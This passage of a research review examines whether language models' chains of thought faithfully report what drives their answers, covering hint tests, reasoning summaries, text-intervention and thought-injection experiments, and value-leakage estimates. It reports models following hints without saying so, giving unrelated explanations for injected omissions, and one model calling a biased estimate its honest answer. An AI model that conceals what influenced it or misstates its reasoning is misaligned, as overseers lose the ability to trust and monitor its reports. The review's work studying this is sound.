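In 883 of the 2,034 runs with a professor's opinion, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not. The reverse happened in only 2. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting his view as a reason for the answer. The classifiers also ranked the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by the panel method, with 98.9%, and seventh by Sonnet's classifications, with 68.3%.

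Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is the correct one, and which is better depends on the purpose. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours the road charge but that it will work out the answer for itself, and then picks the charge only because of the professor. A classifier that looks for any mention would suit someone screening transcripts for possible influences, because it would catch this text. But the text would mislead someone who wants to know why the model chose the charge, because it says the model will work out the answer for itself. If faithfulness means correctly reporting what caused the output, Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to it.

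Language models can also reach different verdicts when they apply the same standard. In August 2026, researchers repeating Chen's test had both Claude 3 Opus and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts using the same instructions. In one transcript, R1 worked through a contract dispute, reached B by legal argument and added that the metadata confirmed B. The older model judged that R1 had relied on the metadata, while the newer one judged that the argument would have led to B without it. Overall, the older model rated R1 significantly less faithful than the newer one did, and its figure was close to Chen's. The choice of classifier may therefore explain much of the low faithfulness rate Chen reported in 2025. It wouldn't explain why R1 followed wrong hints far less often in the repeat than Chen had reported, and the researchers couldn't explain that difference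 either.

### When only a summary is available

How often a test finds a mention of the hint depends on which text it checks. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related keywords separately in the twelve models' chains of thought and in the answer text that a user would see. In 55.4% of 10,506 hint-following runs, the keywords appeared only in the chain of thought. They appeared in both texts in 32.4% of the runs, only in the answer text in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which included the keywords in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

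The keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in a long chain of thought for other reasons, so the 55.4% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the search would have missed paraphrases. Even so, someone who reads only the final answer probably misses many of the hints mentioned in the reasoning.

A summary of the reasoning is more informative than the answer alone, but it too can leave out a mention of the hint that was in the full reasoning. When researchers repeated Chen's test, they had only summaries for the newest Claude models and for all the GPT and Gemini models. They found that GPT-5's summaries usually mentioned the hints it followed, while those of the later GPT-5.6 models rarely did. The newer models may mention hints less often in their reasoning, or OpenAI may have changed how it summarizes that reasoning. Comparing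 different hints on one model is safer, as long as its summaries are equally likely to keep a mention of each hint.

### Whether recent models ignore hints

If a model never follows hints, the test has no runs to examine in which a hint changed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card published with Claude Opus 4 that the model used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 described this kind of test as no longer workable.

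The August 2026 results contradict that stronger claim. All thirty models tested, ten of them Claude models, still followed hints. Newer Claude models followed them less often than the models in Chen's study did, but their rate was well above the near-zero rate that the system cards suggest.

The kind of hint explains part of the disagreement. A user's wrong opinion hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model followed the black squares to a wrong answer on 24% of the questions where it could have switched, and it followed leaked grading code far more often. Someone who tested it only with opinions would conclude that it ignores hints. The hint test still works on recent models if it includes hints they respond to, though it needs more questions to collect enough runs in which the model switches its answer.

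These results warrant some caution. An automated research system ran experiments that a human had designed, and the person in charge was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

### Right hints and wrong hints

The same researchers found that all thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of about 34 percentage points. When they counted any mention of the hint, whether or not the text relied on it, the gap was still about 21 points.

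Some of the gap comes from the way the test works. A right hint can only produce a switch on a question that the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such a question right on a second try without a hint. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31% of the time. The usual correction misses this because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly over the options, but more of them go to the correct one. In the example with 200 switches, suppose the hint was right and 100 switches would have happened anyway. The 48 mentions should then be divided by the other 100, which gives 48% instead of 30%.

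To deal with this, the researchers put each question to the model five times without a hint and dropped any question it got right even once. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained in all thirty models. The samples were small because most models had got only a few dozen questions wrong, but the difference went in the same direction for every model, which is unlikely to be chance. Young describes an even larger difference in work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

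A likely explanation is that a model can usually find a good argument for a correct answer, so its text doesn't need the hint. When the hint is wrong, good arguments tend to be lacking, and the professor's opinion may be the best support available. If so, tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's and Mehta's do, will overstate how often models mention correct ones. The student would be least likely to learn of the professor's influence when the professor was right. She might then take the model's correct answer as independent confirmation of the professor's view, when it was partly copied from that view.

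### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test fails to distinguish unfaithfulness from incompleteness. A model's computation is spread over many parts of a network, and a short text in ordinary language must leave most of it out. A chain of thought could therefore report some of the real causes accurately and still omit the hint.

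Part of this dispute is about what "unfaithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, and Luo and colleagues count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava use "unfaithful" only for text that doesn't match the model's reasoning. But they also make the testable claim that models often omit a hint for lack of room, not because they are unable to report it.

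To test it, they gave models more attempts. They sampled 128 runs for each question and kept the *n* runs that switched to the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs drawn from those *n* mentions it, averaged over the questions:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

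When the hint was a professor's opinion, Google's small model gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, more attempts hardly helped these three models. More attempts did help Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, though less than when the hint was the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava conclude from the rise with more attempts that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

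The rise doesn't show this, because faithful@k cannot fall as *k* grows. Suppose 64 runs switched and 8 of them mentioned the hint. A single run drawn from the 64 has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but a draw of 16 has about a 91% chance of including at least one that does. A model that mentioned hints at random, in one run out of eight, would do as well as Gemma did.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the mentions were random, the curves would grow similarly for every kind of hint, but the curves for metadata and black squares stayed nearly flat. However, growth depends on how often a single run mentions the hint, so if models almost never mention black squares, that curve will stay near zero over a modest number of attempts. Different rates of random mention can therefore explain both the steep curve and the flat ones.

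Their classifier is also inaccurate. When they checked it by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. One false report in 16 runs is enough to count as a success, so false reports could raise faithful@k considerably. They repeated some of their other analyses using only chains of thought without any hint words, and those conclusions held, but this doesn't address the problem with faithful@k.

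Sampling more runs also doesn't give the model more room within each run. The model still determines how long each run is, and saying that a professor favours B takes one short sentence. If lack of room were the main cause, longer chains of thought should mention the hint more often, but Chen found that the ones leaving it out were longer. Faithful@k does show that a model that leaves out a hint in one run may mention it in another, which helps a researcher who can sample many runs of the same question. The student has one transcript, so the rate at *k* = 1 is the one that matters to her.

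Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence for another claim, that a chain of thought can carry a hint's influence without mentioning it. Turpin had found that the arguments in a chain of thought shifted to support the biased answer even when the text didn't mention the biasing feature. The post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* is therefore mistaken in describing Turpin's experiment as roughly holding the chain of thought constant while the biasing feature varies. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that models had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and put them after the original question without the hint. With the professor hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on every set of questions. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the reasoning written without it often raised the probability too, so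 the professor's opinion could influence the answer both through the written reasoning and independently of it.

This is evidence that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always just defend an answer the model has already chosen. But the reasoning still doesn't mention the hint that shaped it.

Omitting the hint matters whether one calls the explanation unfaithful or incomplete. The test selects runs in which adding the hint changed the answer, and chance accounts for only some of those changes. An explanation can't mention everything, but if it mentions any cause, it should mention the hint.

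A high score doesn't prove good reporting either. Luo and colleagues built a procedure that asks a model a question, removes from the prompt whatever the model's explanation didn't credit, and asks again. Any hint that remains is one the explanation mentioned, so a model using the procedure always gets a perfect score on the hint test. Without it, two recent small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, scored 0.225 and 0.120. The procedure could be useful to the student, because it would delete the remark about the professor and give her an answer that the remark didn't influence. But it changes the answer to fit the explanation and doesn't make the model better at reporting what influences it.

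They also told the models to ignore the user's opinion. The scores fell to 0.019 and 0, which means that when the models still followed the hint, they almost never acknowledged it. Perhaps the instruction mainly prevented cases where the models would have followed the hint and acknowledged it.

### Clues that need working out

The hints in these tests are easy to use. A model that reads "the professor favours B" needs no intermediate steps to answer B, so it can follow the hint without writing about it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports very different results for harder clues in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. When a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell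 that it was using the clue.

Suppose the student's prompt gave the professor's choice only as the result of a long calculation. A model that couldn't do the calculation in a single step would have to write some of it down. A monitor could then notice that the calculation was unrelated to traffic and detect the professor's influence, even if the model never wrote that it was following the professor.

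METR's result is reassuring about complicated plans, which a model may be unable to carry out without writing them down, but less so about influences that require no working out. Prioritizing quick results over fairness takes no more calculation than following the professor, so a model could act on that priority throughout an argument without needing to state it.

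## Testing whether the written reasoning determines the answer

A model that can't solve a problem without writing down the steps has to use what it writes. But when a model argues for a road charge and then answers B, it might have answered B after any other argument, or after none. Researchers can check this with text-intervention tests, in which they cut, alter or insert reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

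### Four ways to interfere with the text

In 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four tests of whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences.

| Test | What the researchers do | Result that would count against faithfulness |
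|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer | The model already gives its final answer, so the rest may only defend it |
| Added mistakes | Put an error into one sentence and let the model write the rest | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring the text |
| Paraphrase | Have another model reword the opening sentences | Accuracy falls, so the wording may carry information that readers can't see |
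| Filler text | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Accuracy improves as much as with real reasoning, so the benefit may come from computation that the text doesn't report |

One question says that 30% of the fictional Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning, changing 24% to 20%, the model plainly used the altered sentence. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

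The written reasoning affected the answer much more on some sets of questions than on others. Each score in the last two columns below is roughly the share of runs in which the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Early answering | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
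| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the science questions, the model's answers hardly depended on its written reasoning, probably because it could already answer without it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer without making it more accurate, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model uses its written reasoning.

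Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against a code hidden in its wording. Filler text made of rows of dots didn't raise accuracy, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain why reasoning helps. Accuracy fell slightly on some questions, and Lanham and colleagues suspect this is because rows of dots are unusual text. However, a model that gains nothing from dots could still do computation that it doesn't report while it writes ordinary sentences.

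On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after reasoning than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suggested choosing a smaller model when faithful reasoning is important. Later experiments suggest that size matters less than how hard a question is for the model and how its developers trained it.

Lanham and colleagues also warned that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful, and can be faithful even if the model wrote it after its answer was already fixed.

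### Two routes from the prompt to the answer

Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the written reasoning, or it can bypass the reasoning. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, build their account of faithfulness on this distinction. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer along the path *P* → *C* → *A*, with no shortcut from *P* to *A*. This gives them three requirements:

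- Sufficiency: the reasoning settles the answer. Formally, the entropy $H(A \mid C)$, which measures how uncertain the answer remains for someone who knows the reasoning, is low.
- Completeness: for someone who knows the reasoning, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer. Formally, the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

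To estimate sufficiency, they have a separate language model predict the answer from the reasoning. For the other two they can use attention masks, which prevent some tokens from attending to others. One mask stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the reasoning. The researchers then compare the answer's probabilities with and without each mask, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

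$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

This is zero when the distributions *p* and *q* are identical and grows as they move apart. The two measures are

$$\text{direct effect} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{necessity} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

A low direct effect indicates that the written reasoning is complete. Suppose the student's traffic question has only two options, A and B, and the model never mentions the professor. The remark might bias the written reasoning, which then determines the answer, or it might affect the answer directly.

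| | Remark tilts the argument | Remark acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B with no mask | 90% | 90% |
| Probability of B with the prompt masked | 90% | 60% |
| Probability of B with the reasoning masked | 50% | 90% |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0.23 |
| Necessity | 0.37 | 0 |

The measures correctly detect the shortcut when the remark acts directly on the answer. But when the remark biases the reasoning, the reasoning passes both tests without mentioning the professor. Barez and colleagues' definition of completeness requires the text to disclose the professor's influence, whereas Jia and colleagues' definition only requires that influence to pass through the text. Zaman and Srivastava moved reasoning written under a hint to a prompt without the hint, and found that models do produce such text.

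Another limitation of the masks is that the model could attend to the prompt while it was processing the reasoning. Its activations at those tokens may therefore carry information about the professor that the words don't express, and the answer can draw on that information even when the mask blocks the prompt. So a direct effect of zero doesn't mean that a reader would reach the same answer from the words alone.

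Jia and colleagues compared their measures with how often two models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Four language models, acting as judges, found an acknowledgement in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The mask-based measure of necessity ranked the two models the wrong way round, possibly because an honest acknowledgement repeats something in the prompt. If the model writes that it is answering B because the professor does, masking that sentence changes little, because the student's remark is still in the prompt.

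The mask-based direct effect also becomes unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token, and to compare the total sensitivity for the prompt with the total for the reasoning. This method ranked the two models correctly, but two models are little evidence that it is reliable, and sensitivity to tiny changes may not predict how the answer changes when a sentence is deleted. Jia and colleagues describe all these measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests.

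They also used the idea in a training method they call CoT Gradient, in which only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this method and another with ordinary training, both on maths problems without hints, and then gave both versions wrong hints. The two versions followed the hints about equally often. The reasoning acknowledged the hints less and less with ordinary training, whereas with CoT Gradient the rate of implicit mentions rose to about 90% and the rate of explicit mentions stayed roughly level.

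In a related arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the hinted number appeared in the reasoning, so implicit mentions counted as well as explicit ones. A model can write that number as if it had calculated it. A monitor might notice that the number has no working behind it, but would find no statement that it came from the hint.

### When a change to the text changes the answer

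*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that reasoning text can determine an answer. The researchers chose 50 requests for lists in which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then started the model's reasoning with a sentence of their own, and the model continued as if it had written that sentence. They call this method Thought Injection.

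Each injected sentence told the model to leave the expected item out of its list. An "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while a "plausible" version gave a milder reason, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. Hao and colleagues collected 45,000 responses from three models, and a third of the responses had no injected sentence. The table gives the share of lists that included the expected item.

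| Model | No injection | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

These very large effects rule out the view that a model's reasoning is only a commentary on an answer it has already fixed, but they don't show that the stated reasons had much influence. Every injected sentence contained both a reason and an instruction to avoid the item. Qwen3-235B left the item out almost equally often whether the reason was hatred of humans or something respectable, so the instruction probably caused most of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 responded more to the extreme version, but that version was also more emphatic, with capital letters and a second order to leave the item out. Testing the instruction without a reason would help to separate these influences.

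Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the item. The researchers counted a reply as disclosure only if it restated the injected reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

| Model | Disclosure, extreme reason | Disclosure, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The other replies usually gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues conclude that models conceal what influenced them. The gap between extreme and plausible reasons fits that conclusion, since a model would be more likely to conceal an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans.

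The experiment may make concealment look more common than it is. There were as many follow-up questions as injected runs (30,000), so the percentages appear to include runs in which the model listed the item anyway and had no omission to explain. Under the plausible version, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists. If all its disclosures came from those runs, it disclosed the reason in about 63% of them, not 35%. The same correction would raise its rate under the extreme version only to about 7%.

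Hao and colleagues' standard for disclosure could also count a false explanation as honest. If the instruction caused the omission and the hatred made no difference, a model that named hatred as its reason would be wrong but would still meet the standard. A model that answered "my reasoning told me to leave him out, and I followed it" would be more accurate but might not meet it. Models can also report an injected sentence only if they can still read it when questioned. At least some could, because their replies described it accurately.

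Despite these reservations, the experiment shows that a model's follow-up explanation can be unfaithful even when its original reasoning produced the answer. Injected text determined the answer in most runs, but the models' later explanations usually left it out.

Someone who read the original reasoning would do better, because it explicitly includes the instruction to avoid Einstein. But even that reader wouldn't learn why the instruction was there. In this case the cause was a researcher, while in ordinary use it could be a remark in the prompt or a preference the model acquired in training. A test can show that the answer depends on a line of text without showing what led the model to write it.

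### When the answer survives a change

The opposite inference is just as tempting. If someone can delete any sentence of an argument without changing the answer, it seems that the model wasn't using the argument. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reason in this way. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. Necessity, in their terms, is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the same answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. Their overall score is

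$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

so it is high when every sentence matters and no single one is enough. (SLRC stands for Step-Level Reasoning Capacity.)

| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
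| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

The models had to classify each film review as positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" if it has low necessity and doesn't improve accuracy. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

A simpler explanation for their low scores is that the model saw the original question again along with the remaining sentences. One review reads "very, very slow", and a model that sees those words can call the review negative without five sentences of analysis. It may still have used the analysis when it first answered.

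Basu and Chakraborty consider the possibility that a model has several independent lines of reasoning, any of which would be enough for its answer. They argue that with *k* such lines, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 of them, which is absurd. But this bound implies that GPT-5.4 has at most 1,000 lines of reasoning, so it could have just two. Necessity can be zero even with two sufficient reasons, because removing either one leaves the other to support the answer.

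Their high scores are doubtful too. Given a review and one sentence of analysis, o4-mini reproduced its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing would do so about half the time. A capable model that can read the review should do better than chance. Perhaps the researchers' software often could not read the model's output and counted this as a changed answer. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar error themselves. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, a mistake in reading the answers had given Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, and the corrected figure was 3.5%.

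The conclusion about training is weaker still. It depends partly on Grok-4's reasoning mode, which had low necessity and which Basu and Chakraborty classify as not trained by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that xAI, Grok's developer, hasn't disclosed how it trained that mode, and that they inferred the classification from the model's behaviour. Grok-4 therefore can't be independent evidence that models trained without reinforcement learning behave that way.

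Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there rather than restart the question. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. They ran most of their tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, and collected 21,238 continuations.

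| Questions | Gemma's usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on questions that were harder for it, and the kind of error doesn't explain this. When Jia and Mu changed numbers, Gemma followed the change 3.9% of the time on school maths but 64.5% of the time on a harder set of arithmetic problems. On the general-knowledge questions, which all have the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

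The general pattern seems solid, but the exact rates seem less reliable. Two people checked a random sample and judged that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They put the rate at 15% for general knowledge and 0% for school maths.

These results would explain why Lanham and colleagues' larger model relied less on its reasoning, since most questions were easier for it. They also suggest that written reasoning has the most influence when a model is least able to answer without it. However, when a model follows an inserted error, that doesn't always show that the original reasoning affected its answer. A model that is unsure of a global fact may accept a confident false statement in its own text, as it might accept one from a professor.

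A model may give the same answer after a step in its reasoning is corrupted because it corrects the error in writing, for example with "wait, the problem says 3, not 7." If it instead carries on as if the error weren't there, it may have another way of reaching the answer. These cases are hard to tell apart. When Jia and Mu gave a language model four sets of instructions for sorting the 15,336 continuations in which Gemma hadn't followed the error, the share classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

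A small version of DeepSeek-R1 followed errors in its reasoning in only 5.1% of cases on school maths and 16.8% on hard reasoning problems. Under the standard instructions, it also corrected errors more often than Gemma did. If not following an error were taken as a sign that a model hadn't used its reasoning, the models that check their work most carefully would look the least faithful.

The two studies found seemingly opposite results for the same family of models. Removing a sentence changed DeepSeek-R1-32B's answer to school maths problems 91.3% of the time in Basu and Chakraborty's test, while the smaller R1 model almost never followed a corrupted step in Jia and Mu's. The difference in size may contribute, but the tests also differed. Basu and Chakraborty asked for an answer straight after the remaining sentences, while Jia and Mu let the model write more. A model that depends heavily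 on its reasoning can still recover from an error if it can reason further.

In an artificial setting, researchers can establish that a model has a second route. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small transformers on sums with one intermediate step, such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

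The arithmetic wraps around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. The test of a trained model replaced the 18 with a random number. If the number is 40, a model that relies on the written step answers 21, while a model that works from the original sum still answers 96.

Wang and colleagues trained models on data in which they had deliberately corrupted some of the intermediate steps. When few steps were wrong, the models learned to rely on the written step, but once the proportion passed a certain threshold, they learned to skip it. Models trained with no corrupted steps also learned to rely on the written step, even though skipping it would have fitted the data perfectly too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for the simpler rule, because the written step leaves only one operation to perform.

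When the written step is correct, both kinds of model produce the same three expressions. The expressions are a sound derivation of 96, but they describe how only one kind of model got there. Replacing the 18 distinguishes the two because Wang and colleagues know both possible routes and chose a change that makes them lead to different answers. For the traffic question, no one has a list of the possible routes. If the answer stays at B after someone deletes the line about cost, the model may be relying on the line about ring roads, on similar unwritten reasoning about cost, or on the professor.

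### Which steps make the difference

Deleting or corrupting a sentence creates text that the model would never have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, leave the text as it is and instead restart the model from different points in it. At each point they sample about 50 continuations and record how many reach the same final answer as the original response. The importance of a step *a*, added to the text so far *s*, is what reinforcement learning researchers call its advantage:

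$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*V*(*s*) is the probability, before the model writes the step, that it will reach the original answer, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the probability afterwards. In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice suspected that it had made an error. It first wondered whether it had misread the problem, and the probability didn't change. Later it suspected that its coordinates for point A were wrong, which they were, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, giving that step an advantage of 0.42.

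Du and colleagues applied this to Qwen3 models on maths problems and called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were relatively rare. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one, while responses to school maths often contained none, which agrees with Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty.

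They also tested whether a reader could pick out the consequential steps. Capable language models did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps are, but they scored well below the maximum that sampling noise allows. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but on responses that ended in a correct answer it found only a small part of what there was to find. Someone who reads a correct chain of thought and picks the line that determined the answer is therefore quite likely to be wrong, even if every line is true.

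A step can contribute to the answer even if its advantage is small. Suppose a model reliably solves long multiplications by writing out the working. Its chance of reaching the right answer is near 100% before it writes anything, so no line of the working can raise that chance much, even though the model couldn't find the answer without the working. Du and colleagues overlook this when they interpret their results for Qwen3-1.7B. With thinking mode on, 61% of responses were already likely to end correctly at the first step, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began responding. The result fits equally well if the model hadn't yet solved them but would do so in its written reasoning.

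Probes can help here because they measure what the model represents at a given moment, not which answers its continuations reach. In 2026, Boppana and colleagues used probes to find models that had settled on an answer while still writing their reasoning. They call such reasoning performative. Du and colleagues cite this work as showing that models can keep writing long after settling on an answer. Similarly, the grid-world model's preferred move usually settled about halfway through its text.

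Reasoning after that point can't have produced the answer in the ordinary sense, but it may still have had a function. A model that checks a correct calculation will keep its answer, but it might have changed the answer if it had found a mistake. The text before that point may also have determined the answer. The reasoning would be misleading if it presented the question as still open, for example with a promise to weigh the bus line fairly, when the model's activations already favoured the road charge and nothing it wrote about buses would change that.

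Even a perfect measurement of every step would leave out part of the explanation. Suppose 80% of runs end in B when the prompt includes the student's remark, and 96% do once the model has written its opening line about the cost of driving. The opening line has an advantage of 0.16, more than the rest of the argument can add. It is a real cause of the answer, and the text states it. But the remark may have made the model more likely to open with cost, and restarting the model after the prompt can't detect that, because every run includes the remark. A researcher would have to remove the remark and count how often the model still opens with cost.

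## Which tests detect a reason that is never stated as a premise

A value can shape a model's answer without appearing in the model's stated argument. Whether a test detects this depends on how the value influences the answer.

### Four routes from a value to an answer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, say 30 million, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts swapped the causes. The user wanted the most accurate estimate either way, but models tended to give estimates on the side of the threshold that helped the good cause.

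Suppose a model prefers the good cause. It believes that there are about 120,000 giraffes but is unsure how many spots each one has. Its preference could reach the estimate by four routes:

- As a stated premise: the model writes that it should aim above 30 million to help the good cause.
- Directly, past the written reasoning: the working comes to 28.8 million, and the model answers 32 million.
- Through the weight it gives to stated considerations: the model writes that a giraffe might have anywhere from 200 to 280 spots. Without the bet it would have taken the middle value, 240, and reached 28.8 million. With the bet it finds the higher counts more convincing, settles on 270 and reaches 32.4 million.
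- Through the choice of when to stop: the model reaches 28.8 million, doubts its spot count and tries again. The next count gives 32.4 million, and it stops checking.

Omitting a consideration is an extreme case of weighting, because it gives the consideration zero weight. An example is the argument for a road charge that leaves out who can afford to pay it.

The direct route sometimes leaves a break in the text. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) describes models that reason towards one answer and then abruptly switch to the one a bias favours, with or without a justification. The other two unstated routes leave no break, because the answer follows from the last thing the model wrote.

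### How the choice of when to stop creates a bias

Suppose that each fresh estimate has a 0.5 probability of landing on the good side of the threshold, whatever the earlier estimates were. The model stops as soon as it gets a favourable estimate, and after an unfavourable one it tries again, up to twice. It ends on the bad side only if all three estimates are unfavourable, which has a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%. So 87.5% of its answers favour the good cause. Betley and colleagues measure bias as

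$$\text{bias} = 2(p - 0.5)$$

where *p* is the share of answers on the good side. A model that ignores the bet scores 0, and one that always helps the good cause scores 1. Here the bias is 2(0.875 − 0.5), or 0.75.

Every step can be true. Each estimate can be sensible, and the model might equally have produced it without the bet. Only the decision to accept the estimate depends on the good cause. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not fitted to data.

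The example also shows why the length of the reasoning is a poor guide to bias.

| Estimates the model makes | Share of runs | Favourable answers among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 100% |
| Two | 25% | 100% |
| Three | 25% | 50% |

The longest runs look balanced, although the model follows the same rule in every run. Betley and colleagues found that most models showed less bias when they reasoned for longer, but they warn against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. They also found that models tended to reason for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side, as we would expect if the models were following a stopping rule.

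Real models may do more than stop selectively. In one transcript from the paper, where a low estimate would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowers its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold. This looks more like steady adjustment than fresh estimates. The model also writes that 48 million is its honest answer regardless of the framing, so this text does contain a false step.

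In the worked example, half the runs stop after one estimate. Their transcripts could be identical to those of an unbiased model, so a reader could not detect the bias from one such transcript.

### Predicting the answer to a changed prompt

A good explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict what the model would have answered in other circumstances. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test of this, called counterfactual simulation. A predictor first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The predictor then tries again with the model's explanation as well. Only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour, for the same reason that Nisbett and Wilson compared people's reports with the guesses of outside observers.

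For instance, a reader of the traffic argument learns that the model ruled out the bus line because changing people's habits would take years. She could predict that the model would choose the bus line if a trial had already filled the buses, and then test the prediction by asking the model.

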